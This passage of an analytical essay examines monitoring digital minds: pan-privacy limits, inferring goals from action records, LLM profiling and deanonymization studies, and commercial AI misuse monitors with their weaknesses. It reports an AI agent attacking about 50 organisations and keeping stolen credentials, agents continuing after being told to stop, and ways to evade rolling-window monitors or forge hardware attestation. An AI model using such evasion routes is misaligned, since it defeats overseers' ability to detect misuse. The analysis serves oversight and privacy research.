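They also point out that ordinary ways of saving memory aren't pan-private, because the data that remains can still do harm if stolen. For example, a monitor that keeps full records of a random 1% of people uses little memory, but a thief who steals that memory gets everything recorded about those people.

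### Subpoenas and break-ins

Pan-privacy is much harder to achieve when someone looks at the memory more than once. *Differential Privacy in New Settings* (Dwork, 2010) distinguishes announced intrusions, such as a subpoena, from unannounced ones, such as a hack.

After an announced intrusion, the monitor can protect people by randomising its memory again. It replaces each 1 with a bit that has a 60% chance of being 1, and each 0 with the result of a fair coin flip. This blurs the link between what the court saw and what the monitor now holds, but it also shrinks the gap between buyers and non-buyers from 10 percentage points to 1. An estimate of the same quality would then need about a million people instead of 10,000. Randomising again after a second subpoena would multiply that number by another hundred.

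A monitor can't time this if the intrusion is a hack, because hacks are unannounced. Dwork and colleagues prove that no monitor with a fixed amount of memory can estimate the share of buyers and remain pan-private against even two unannounced intrusions. The intruder might look just before and just after one purchase. To hide the buyer, any change in the monitor's state that Jessie's purchase could cause must be one that anyone else's purchase could cause too. Over a long enough stream of purchases, the monitor then can't distinguish one person buying the part repeatedly from a whole population buying it.

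If the intruder can watch the memory continually, a larger memory doesn't help either, and the error is proportional to the size of the population. Amin and colleagues show that pan-privacy against several intrusions, in its strict form with no δ term, is equivalent to having people randomise their own data before the monitor receives it. Under that definition, letting the monitor see what people really did has no benefit.

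Encryption avoids some of this. Feldman, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics*, consider devices that each record whether an event, such as a crash, has ever happened on them. Without encryption, protecting a device against continual snooping multiplies the error in the overall count by roughly the square root of the number of updates, or about 19 for a year of daily updates. The extra error disappears if each device encrypts its state so that only the server can decrypt it, and re-encrypts it at every update so that a snooper can't see whether it changed. They also prove that any accurate solution to this problem could be used to build public-key encryption, so the cryptography is unavoidable.

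A monitor that judges individuals can expose their history even if the keyholders decrypt only verdicts. If they will decrypt verdicts from a copied state, a thief can use those verdicts to recover the history one partner item at a time.

### Why a private memory can't catch anyone

Pan-privacy does not resolve the whole dilemma. If a monitor's stored state would reveal almost nothing about a person to a thief, the monitor can also learn almost nothing about that person from it, even after years of observing their actions.

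On the day before someone orders part D of the four-part plot, pan-privacy requires the monitor's state to be nearly the same whether or not that person has bought A, B and C. When the order for D arrives, the monitor has only that order and its state to use in deciding whether to raise an alarm. The e^ε bound on differentially private alarms therefore applies here too, even if the overseer puts no privacy limit on the alarm itself.

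Dwork treats it as an advantage that pan-privacy prevents a program from keeping a file on a "person of interest", which an ordinary program could do even with a small memory. Users of a library or a search engine would want that protection. But a long-memory monitor exists to keep such files, so no design can make it both fully pan-private and good at catching individuals.

An overseer could use pan-private totals to watch for trends, but even that requires data from many more people when there are many possible trends. Cheu and Ullman (2020) study how to find the most common of *d* traits in a population in *The Limits of Pan Privacy and Shuffle Privacy for Learning and Estimation*. An ordinary differentially private analysis, which keeps the raw data until the end, needs a number of people proportional to log *d*, while a pan-private one needs at least √*d*. If *d* is a million, those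 figures are about 14 and 1,000 before constant factors.

The difference is much larger for learning which combination of traits predicts something. For one standard type of combination, which depends on whether the number of chosen traits present is odd or even, the number of people needed rises from about *d*, the number of traits, to about 2^(*d*/2). With 40 traits, it rises from about 40 people to about a million. A pan-private monitor would therefore be especially hard to use for overseers who don't yet know which combinations are dangerous and need to learn them from the data.

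### A catalogue of harms

The mathematics leaves the third premise of the dilemma, that a monitor must keep a lot of information for a long time, true for some harms and false for others. A catalogue of real cases, sorted by the smallest memory that would have caught each one, would show how often it is true. A few of the examples so far are easy to place:

| Slow harm | Memory needed |
|---|---|
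| A manager steals enough parcels to double the usual loss | One score |
| An attacker sends hundreds of variations of one forbidden request | One score |
| Someone collects the four parts of a known machine | Four bits |
| Someone collects the parts of a machine that nobody has thought of | Nearly the whole list of purchases |

Researchers could build the catalogue from closed investigations of fraud, espionage, weapons smuggling and AI misuse. For each case, they would replay the records through monitors limited to different amounts of memory, such as ten bytes, a kilobyte and a megabyte per person, and note the smallest that raised an alarm in time. They would have to fix each monitor's rules using only what people knew before the crime, because almost any plot can be reduced to a four-item checklist in hindsight. They should also run the same monitors on innocent people's records. Cases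 should be weighted by the damage done, since a single attack that required a full history to catch might matter more than a thousand small thefts that one score could catch.

If nearly all of the serious damage came from harm that a monitor can count or list, full action histories would be hard to justify, because a few scores per person would be enough to catch most of it. But that finding would be less reassuring if it came only from solved cases. Investigators are more likely to solve crimes that fit patterns they already know, so the harms that need the longest memory are probably the ones most often missing from their files.

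## How much of a mind can be inferred from its actions

A record of someone's actions, even a complete one, reveals much about their mind only if someone can infer thoughts from actions. People do this every day when they guess what a stranger is trying to do, and psychologists have a mathematical account of how they do it.

### Working backwards from actions to aims

An observer can guess what someone wants by asking which goal would make their actions sensible. This is called inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and looks for actions that serve it, while an observer starts with the actions and looks for the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write this as a version of Bayes' rule:

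P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is how likely the goal was before the observer saw anything. The term before it comes from a model of planning in which people usually choose the option that best serves their goal, but sometimes don't. The number β describes how consistently they choose the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose it.

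Suppose that 100,000 of a billion digital people own all four parts of the prohibited machine, and that 100 of them are plotters and the rest are hobbyists. The parts alone can't tell the two groups apart. But each buyer also makes three choices between an open option and a discreet one: whether to use one shop or four, whether to have parcels sent home or to a rented locker, and whether to ask other enthusiasts for advice or work alone. Each discreet option costs 3 points in money and trouble. Secrecy is worth 5 points to a plotter each time and nothing to a hobbyist, so being discreet gains a plotter 2 points and loses a hobbyist 3. With β = 1, the usual formula gives:

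P(discreet | plotter) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

P(discreet | hobbyist) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

Each discreet choice is therefore about 18.6 times as likely from a plotter. If the choices are independent, the ratios multiply:

| Discreet choices seen | Chance that the buyer is a plotter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 87% |

The first row is the chance before the observer has seen any of the choices. None of the three choices is suspicious alone, but together they make a very unlikely explanation the probable one. A longer record helps most with people who behave inconsistently. If β were 0.2 for everyone, a plotter would be only 1.7 times as likely as a non-plotter to make a discreet choice, and the observer would need about 17 such choices, instead of three, to become equally sure.

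Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 volunteers 99 short animations of an "alien" moving through a maze towards one of three marked places, and asked them to rate how likely each destination was. The best version of the model, in which the alien could change its mind, had a correlation of 0.97 with the volunteers' average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. A crude rule based only on the latest move did almost as well, at 0.96, because most of the animations were easy.

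The two differed when the alien's latest moves fitted destinations A and B equally well. If the alien had earlier walked around a wall, ignoring a gap that led more directly to B, the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The crude rule missed this because it no longer took the detour into account. A monitor with a long memory has much the same advantage over one that judges each order alone.

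In a second experiment, volunteers saw a whole path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the model that allowed the goal to change, but only 0.57 with a model that assumed one fixed goal. A monitor that treats ten years of purchases as steps towards a single goal would similarly misjudge anyone whose goals changed in that time.

These correlations show that the model predicts what human observers will guess. They don't show that the guesses are right about real people, whose possible aims aren't listed in advance like the three lettered goals on the map.

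### Many aims fit the same actions

The example with the four parts reached 87% only because it allowed for just two kinds of buyer. Suppose one hobbyist in a hundred cares about privacy for its own sake and values secrecy exactly as much as a plotter does. There are then about ten private hobbyists for every plotter, and they make the same choices as plotters. After three discreet choices, the chance that the buyer is a plotter is about 9% instead of 87%, and further discreet choices can barely raise it. An analyst who overlooked these hobbyists would be confidently wrong about most of the people the monitor flagged, and the people misjudged would be those who most minded being watched.

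Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function is a list of how much an agent values each situation or action. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The most trivial one values everything at zero, so every behaviour is equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly beats the alternatives, which gives the observer a definite answer but not necessarily the true one.

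Seeing the same agent in different circumstances can narrow down its possible goals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent chooses with a particular kind of randomness, an observer can recover its rewards, apart from a constant. The observer must watch the agent either in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors, which are the rates at which it values the future less than the present. A private hobbyist and a plotter may buy parts in the same way for years, but if a club offers them supervised use of a licensed machine, the hobbyist is likely to accept and the plotter isn't. Long records are revealing partly because they are more likely to include a choice that distinguishes the two.

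People also make mistakes, and a longer record can't solve that problem. Suppose someone buys parts A, B and C, and then a version of D that doesn't fit. They may have wanted a harmless display model, or they may have wanted the working machine and ordered carelessly. The observer has to infer both the person's aims and their competence from the same evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any set of goals (a "reward function"), given a suitable "planner", the process that turns goals into actions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. And for every sensible explanation there is another, about equally simple, in which the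 person has the opposite goals and always picks the worst way of pursuing them. The problem remains even if the observer can predict everything the person will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how people think that can't be learned from behaviour alone. Humans largely share such assumptions, which is presumably why they often agree about who is being irrational. The proof therefore limits an observer of a brain emulation less than an observer of an AI with no human original. Long records can still do harm, because an observer with roughly correct assumptions may learn a great deal, and one with the wrong assumptions will still produce a profile.

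### What researchers can infer from human records

Researchers were drawing conclusions about people from their digital records long before they had language models to help. Early studies used Facebook likes to predict personality, a practice the Cambridge Analytica scandal made notorious. Other research showed that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone data.

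Language models can now read records that older programs could not use. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that a filter flagged as containing self-descriptions, then asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong guesses and missed people.

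| Attribute | Language model | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

For at least half of the people whose country or gender the model settled on correctly, the first 5% of the history was enough. This suggests that a short retention window may not hide such facts, though some of the clues were obvious (Brazilians, for instance, often wrote in Portuguese).

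The more private attributes were harder to infer. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian volunteers. The best single source scored 0.83 for religion, but only 0.62 for income and 0.52 for how the person had voted.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It recognised only half of the women as women, placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, and did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people over 45. Such a model quickly exposes private facts about people who fit the stereotypes, and it describes everyone else falsely.

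Language models can also be used to work out who wrote something. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, removed the details that directly identified them, and asked an AI agent to name them. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. In a larger test of matching forum accounts to professional profiles, the system found 45.1% of the matches while keeping 99% of its answers correct, and an older method found 0.1%. On a harder test with Reddit users, the system found only 2.8% of the matches at the same level of accuracy.

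A monitor's records already identify the person, so the results matter more for designs that store someone's messages, purchases and posts in separate files to stop anyone from combining them. If the writing in each file is distinctive enough, someone may be able to link the files even after the names are removed.

Personality is much harder to infer than nationality. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models transcripts of 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models' personality ratings had a correlation of at most 0.27 on any item with a questionnaire the same people had filled in. Yet when the researchers ran one model repeatedly on the same interviews, its ratings agreed closely. An auditor who checked only whether a monitor gave the same answer twice could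 easily mistake consistency for accuracy.

Some researchers have tried to simulate whole individuals with "digital twins". Each twin is an ordinary language model given a file about someone and asked to answer as they would, so it is much less than a digital person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and compared their answers with the twins' answers on 164 outcomes.

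| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's on each question's scale. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 the model reached with no information about the person. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether the twins' answers distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues compare its size with the correlation between height and intelligence. They also discuss an earlier study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. Those twins predicted people's answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers.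 But the data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews had already revealed about the survey answers.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a language model trained on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and experimental results. Chiron's ratings of people's psychological traits had an average correlation of 0.390 with their self-reports, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for leading general-purpose models. It also predicted 50.4% of people's withheld answers and choices across 29 domains, compared with 39.3 to 41.8% for the general-purpose models.

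A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the differences between people. A profile this accurate is better than a guess but far too weak to convict anyone. These results don't show that long records are safe, because most of the studies used much less data than a monitor would hold, and their averages may hide a minority whom the methods profile very accurately. The system that Lermen and colleagues built was accurate because it could give no answer when its confidence was low. A profiler that did the same might fail with most people but expose some almost completely.

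None of these studies looked for a secret plan either. They inferred stable facts about people, or people's answers to questionnaires. A person's vote or level of anxiety is quite different from what that person intends to do with four machine parts.

### Predicting an action without knowing the reason

An observer can often predict what someone will do without knowing why. Suppose a digital person already owns parts A, B and C, and is equally likely to be a hobbyist or a plotter. If 90% of both groups go on to buy D, the observer can be 90% sure that this person will buy it without knowing whether it is for a hobby or a plot. Conversely, an observer might know that someone is torn between leaving their employer and staying, but be unable to predict which they will choose.

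Ye and colleagues treat measuring traits and predicting behaviour as separate tasks, although one model does both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in the extreme case, an observer can predict every action perfectly and still be unable to tell what the person wants.

An accurate forecast of someone's purchases therefore doesn't show that the forecaster has access to their thoughts. This helps defenders of long records a little. An overseer can use the forecast to delay the order for part D without inferring the buyer's aims. But accusing someone of a plot, or deciding to let the hobbyists keep their parts, requires inferring aims, and the methods are weakest at that.

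Records of a digital person's actions can expose private facts even when they are little use for predicting their behavior. If someone writes to a bereavement group every Sunday, the record reveals their grief even if nobody can guess what they will do on Monday.

### When the person is software

The human studies probably understate how much a digital person's record would contain. A phone doesn't usually record what its owner says over dinner, but every message a digital person sends is actuation, so a monitor could keep them all, with exact times. The closest evidence from software is *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which found that an AI agent's visible choices can reveal information in its hidden state, although a single choice may have several explanations.

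A digital person's actions can reveal less of their mind when they run fast. Someone who runs at a thousand times human speed and orders a part with two-day delivery waits about five and a half subjective years for it. They may spend much of that time thinking about things they never mention to anyone. Even a complete log of their actions could capture only a little of their mental life, though a fast person who writes many letters would produce an enormous log.

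The methods might also fail on minds that aren't like ours. Baker and colleagues stress that inferring goals from behaviour requires strong prior knowledge of what agents tend to want. Human psychology would supply much of that knowledge for a recent brain emulation, but an AI with no biological original might act for reasons people wouldn't guess, such as collecting machine parts because it likes their serial numbers. If a language model can't recognise a 50-year-old who understands software, it probably won't do well with such an AI, and its answers may sound just as confident.

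Copying could supply the missing knowledge. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI can produce a population of identically motivated agents, along with large datasets for predicting their behaviour. Forty copies running for a year produce forty years of behaviour. In the example with the discreet choices, the three revealing choices could come from three different copies in a single week. If the copies share an aim, the overseer can combine their records and be as sure about all forty as it would be about one copy that made all three choices.

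A profile of one copy also describes the others. Suppose investigators find that one of forty copies is a plotter, and think there is a 50% chance that the plan is older than the copying and that every copy has kept it. The chance that each of the other 39 is a plotter then rises from one in ten million to at least 50%, though they may have done nothing except share a past with the first. One copy can't fully consent to this on behalf of the others, just as someone who publishes their DNA can't fully consent for an identical twin, much of whose DNA is also revealed. Deleting one copy's history does little to protect its privacy while the overseer keeps the other copies' histories.

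Copies diverge over time, so one copy's actions gradually reveal less about another's mind. A plan that one copy made last month reveals little about a copy that split off ten subjective years ago, but a fear or habit from before the split may last much longer.

Exact copies also make experiments possible. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could experiment on a copy to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use it on the whole "copy clan". An overseer could experiment on a copy in the same way to learn about its aims. It could put the copy in a simulated market, vary the prices and the risk of getting caught, and see whether the copy still orders part D. It could also run the copy at several speeds, so that the same delivery meant a shorter or longer wait for the copy. This might resemble the changes in discount factor that Cao and colleagues describe.

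Experiments on a copy of the person would probably reveal far more than any log, but they go beyond watching the person's actions from outside. The overseer needs the person's complete internal state to make the copy, and then deceives the copy, who is a new person, to learn about the original. A rule that limits overseers to checking actions would have to ban these experiments explicitly, because an analyst who ran one could truthfully say that they had only observed behaviour.

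### Looking inside instead

If a long action history can reveal much of a mind, a brief inspection of the mind itself might be less intrusive than keeping the history. The inspection can also find thoughts that never led to an action and harm done entirely within the mind. But it may miss a plan that the person has erased from their own memory and left with a partner, while the history would still show the orders.

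When a person makes a mistake, such as ordering the wrong version of part D, an inspector who can examine their mind could look at what they expected the part to do, whereas an observer of their behaviour can only guess. The proof that aims cannot be separated from errors applies to observers who see only behaviour, and an inspector would have at least some evidence about how the person plans.

An inspector that searched everyone's mind would find many thoughts that lead nowhere. Suppose that 1% of a billion people have at some time imagined building the machine, while only 100 are really trying to. The inspector would have to tell ten million daydreamers from 100 plotters. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could mistake no more than one daydreamer in 100,000 for a plotter. Acting takes money and effort, so many idle thoughts never lead to action. An action monitor never has to consider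 most of the daydreamers because they haven't ordered anything.

People also have more control over a record of their actions than over what an inspector might find. An inspection could give them some control if it happened only at their request. The hobbyist could ask for one and clear their name in an hour.

But voluntary inspections tend not to stay voluntary. Suppose the 99,900 hobbyists who own the four parts all ask for an inspection, except the one in a hundred who particularly value privacy. That leaves roughly 1,000 hobbyists uninspected alongside the 100 plotters. The chance that any one of them is a plotter has risen from 0.1% to about 9%, so their refusal has become evidence against them. A law could forbid overseers to count a refusal as evidence, but it would be hard to stop them from noticing who refused.

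Both methods discourage lawful behaviour. People who know that the monitor keeps everything may avoid a hobby that looks suspicious or put off writing to a lawyer, and the example of the private hobbyists suggests that they may also avoid being discreet. They can still think what they like, but someone who expects an inspection may lose that freedom too. However, permanent records affect everyone all the time, while an inspection that only follows a specific alarm might hardly trouble people who don't expect one.

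Misusing an inspection of a digital mind could do far more harm than stealing a log. A stolen log reveals a person's past, but someone who gains access to the mind may be able to copy the person, question the copy indefinitely, or change what it wants. Bostrom and Shulman expect that electronic interventions could directly reprogram digital minds' goals. Truly read-only access would prevent the changes but not the copying, because whoever can read a digital mind completely can also duplicate it. The owner of the hardware may already have this power, but an official inspection system would give it to more people.

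Policing a digital person's actions is still better than inspecting their mind when the monitor needs to remember only a little. A four-item checklist or a single score reveals much less than even a careful inspection, and anyone who never triggers the monitor can keep their thoughts entirely private. Policing actions is also better when nobody can limit an inspection to one question, or when inspectors can't reliably tell a plan from a fantasy.

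The comparison changes when the overseer wants to infer everyone's intentions from a complete record of their actions. In the example, a checklist would pick out 100,000 people who own all four parts. To infer which are hobbyists and which are plotters, the monitor would need detailed histories of those people. Since it can't identify them in advance, it would have to keep such histories for the whole billion. Alternatively, it could keep only the checklist, and investigators could ask each of the 100,000 what the parts are for. They could then request a narrow inspection of those whose answers didn't satisfy them.

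That inspection would intrude less overall than the log if an independent body had approved a single question in advance, and if the inspector reported only the answer and reliably forgot the rest. It would intrude more on the 100,000 people inspected. Most of them are innocent, so they should have a right to contest the result and to compensation. The other 999,900,000 people would avoid having a permanent file. This works only for dangers that can be put on a checklist, because for any other danger there is no short list of people to inspect.

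### An experiment with known aims

Nobody has measured how much a long action history reveals about a mind compared with a narrow inspection. Researchers could measure this with AI agents, because they can choose the agents' instructions and read their internal states.

1. They give each agent a private aim. Some have to collect parts for a machine that the rules of a simulated economy prohibit, some want the same parts for a hobby, and some are hobbyists who also prefer to be discreet. Others have to consider the plot seriously and then reject it.
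2. They give every agent several private facts that have nothing to do with the machine, such as a grudge against a colleague or a wish to leave its job.
3. The agents live in the simulated economy for a long time. Some are copies of each other, and some have a design that the analysts have never studied.
4. One group of analysts receives only action histories, in versions that cover one month, one year or the whole period. A second group may put one fixed question to a program that reads the agents' internal states.
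5. The researchers set both methods to catch the same share of plotters. They then compare how many innocent agents each method flags and how many of the unrelated private facts each group of analysts can work out.

The researchers would know the true answers, so they wouldn't have to rely on questionnaires or human observers' guesses. The fifth step matters most, because the goal of the proposal to police only actions was a method that catches plotters and reveals nothing else. The researchers should also let some of the second group's analysts ask whatever they like, to measure what the group could learn if it broke the rules.

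Aims in an agent's instructions may be easier to find than aims it has developed over years, which could favour either method. The researchers would also need good reason to think that the agents aren't digital people, because otherwise they would be committing the intrusion they were trying to measure.

If analysts with full histories could name the unrelated facts hardly more often than analysts who knew only each agent's design and job, the fourth premise of the dilemma would be much weaker than critics think. If longer histories kept helping analysts name those facts after they had stopped improving the detection of plotters, each year of records beyond that point would reduce privacy without improving safety.

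## Whether a protected record stays protected

A revealing record does little harm as long as nobody can misuse it. Supporters of access rules, minimal verdicts and encryption all promise to prevent misuse, and a digital person might need that protection to last for centuries of its own time.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a monitor that links a customer's requests over time without letting the company's staff read them. These are the closest systems in use to a long-memory monitor that works on records its maker can't see.

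### Leaving the records with the customer

In its August preview of Private Safety Processing, OpenAI described roughly these steps:

1. A customer sends a request to a model, and automated checks judge that request alone, as they did before.
2. The customer's own infrastructure stores the request and the answer. Alternatively, OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems read related interactions together. They look for patterns such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards, or an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
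4. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and decides whether to act against the account.
5. A customer who disagrees can investigate using its own records, and can choose to show some of them to OpenAI.

OpenAI's staff can't see what set off the alarm, so a customer who wants to prove the alarm was false may have to give up some of the privacy the system was protecting.

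Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is an alternative to its 30-day rule for eligible customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and later press reports describe these steps:

1. The customer's own cloud account stores the prompts and responses, under the customer's keys and access rules.
2. Automated systems check a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
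3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team looks up the flagged conversations, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

The system is meant for attacks like the one Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. An AI agent attacked about 50 organisations, handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

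Both systems have moved beyond the preview stage. Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. OpenAI had promised to start its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. OpenAI's developer documentation now includes the system and refers customers to that paper. It also shows that the strength of the protection depends on which arrangement a customer has:

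| Arrangement | Where the content is | When OpenAI's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Never, apart from the exception below |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages | If the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | When it is flagged |

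Under every arrangement, OpenAI keeps images that might show child sexual abuse and has people review them. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers with written notice. The second arrangement makes an exception for legal demands, so someone can presumably decrypt the logs.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should know where the company stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. Both companies are fairly clear about where they store records. Anthropic doesn't say how long its rolling window is, and Help Net Security points out that this matters to anyone assessing what an attacker could hide by spacing out their activity. Keeping the length secret makes the window harder for an attacker to wait out, but it also means customers can't judge what the monitor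 can catch.

Both companies say that software, not staff, reads the content the monitor checks. In their announcements, they don't explain where the readable copy exists during a check, or what would stop an engineer from changing the software to send a copy elsewhere.

### Who holds the keys

Both systems give custody of the records to the customer, usually a large organisation. This suits a bank that doesn't want to share its clients' secrets with an AI company. It protects the bank's employees less, because their employer controls the log of their conversations with the AI. Anthropic says its customers have long monitored for "insider risk", meaning harm by their own staff, and now want help monitoring AI agents too. So the organisation that holds a record may be the one that the person being monitored most wants to keep it from.

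For a digital person, the equivalent of the customer is probably the host, meaning whoever owns or runs the hardware. Suppose a digital person writes to a lawyer about leaving an abusive host. If the host holds the keys to the record, the host can read that message even though the overseer can't. The monitor's alerts would also go to the host, including any about signs that the host had kidnapped the digital person.

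A digital person who is given the key to the record has nowhere private to keep it. If they memorize it, it is stored in the memory of a machine that the host controls, and if someone copies them, every copy will know it. If they write it down on a rented server, the server's owner could read it.

A host who can read the person's mind has little need for the action record, so encrypting the record against that host protects almost nothing unless something also stops the host from reading the mind. Encryption can still keep out thieves and curious officials, who can't get at the mind so easily.

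Whoever holds a record can also delete it. If a hobbyist is falsely accused of buying part C, a host with the only copy of the record that would clear them can destroy it. Sealed fingerprints in a public log would reveal that a record was missing but couldn't restore it. This is a reason to store the encrypted record in several places, though each extra copy gives thieves another target.

An independent custodian seems better than the host. It could be a public trustee, an organisation that represents digital people, or several bodies that each hold part of the key. The custodian would have to give the monitor access to the record without having access itself, using hardware that somebody owns.

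### Hardware that its owner can't open

Axoflow, a company that sells software for handling security logs, points out that a provider's processors still hold prompts in readable form while they compute, because homomorphic encryption is so slow. Secure hardware, also called confidential computing, is meant to make the processor the only place where the data are readable. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, so an administrator who inspects the memory sees scrambled numbers.

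The custodian still has to know that a protected area exists and what is running in it. It can find out by remote attestation, which usually works as follows:

1. When the processor loads the monitor's program, it calculates a short fingerprint of the code. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that belongs to that chip.
3. The custodian checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also compares the fingerprint with that of a version that auditors have examined.
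4. If both checks succeed, the custodian sends the record's key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The monitor could read two years of someone's orders and release one word. If the operator replaced the monitor with a program that printed the person's letters, the fingerprint would change and the custodian would withhold the key.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

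Whether a record stays protected depends partly on who approves updates to the monitor. A monitor has to change as people discover new dangers, and somebody must approve each new version's fingerprint. An operator who can do this alone can approve a version that leaks. Attestation shows which program is running, but people still have to decide whether that program is harmless. Incidents also put the record at risk, because engineers trying to explain why a monitor missed an attack will want to see the data it recorded.

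The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations. An attacker with those keys could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Chip makers generally don't count physical attacks of this kind among the threats the protection is designed to stop.

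That exclusion is reasonable for a company worried about hackers in another country, but much less reassuring for a digital person, whose host has the machine in the building and can work on it for years.

A digital person can't reliably check the attestation on their own either. Everything they perceive comes through the host's hardware, so a dishonest host could show them a convincing certificate for a machine that doesn't exist. Someone who doesn't run on that hardware, such as a biological human or a digital person hosted elsewhere, has to check for them.

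Secure hardware means trusting a chip maker, a code auditor and whoever guards the building instead of the operator's staff. This is an improvement if those parties have no shared interest in reading the record, but it achieves very little if the host owns the building, chooses the auditor and approves the updates.

### Two million baited prompts

The security company Dragos recently tested how well promises about records hold when nobody expects a check. Moore (2026) summarises the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks*: three providers were breached, prompts were stolen and zero-retention settings were ignored.

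From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own bait, such as a web address or a password for an empty Amazon cloud account, so anyone who later used the bait revealed which route had leaked. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that the team traced about 2,000 routes between customers and models.

At least three providers did not know that intruders were in their systems until the researchers told them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, dates the earliest break-in to mid-July. McDaniel reports tens of thousands of attempts to use a couple of hundred stolen cloud keys, some within hours. One AI lab opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts that carried a zero-retention flag. Several hundred of the routes passed through a system that nobody could identify.

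McDaniel's employer sells tools that keep passwords out of prompts, so it benefits from alarming results. And if software opens a link during the original request, that doesn't prove anyone stored the prompt. But McDaniel also reports that scrapers returned to some links two or three days later, so something had almost certainly kept the addresses.

Many of these prompts went through routers, which pass each request to a company that runs the model. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, announced that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (points of access to particular models) from its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It had still not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind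 OpenRouter* (2026).

The results show that a customer can have a valid promise from one company while three others handle the same data. A digital person's order might similarly pass through a gateway, a monitor, a network company and a shop. The results can't show how often a carefully run archive would leak, because some of these requests went to the cheapest seller in an open market. The test also sets only a lower limit on the number of leaks, since an intruder who read the prompts without touching the bait would have gone undetected.

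### Courts and new purposes

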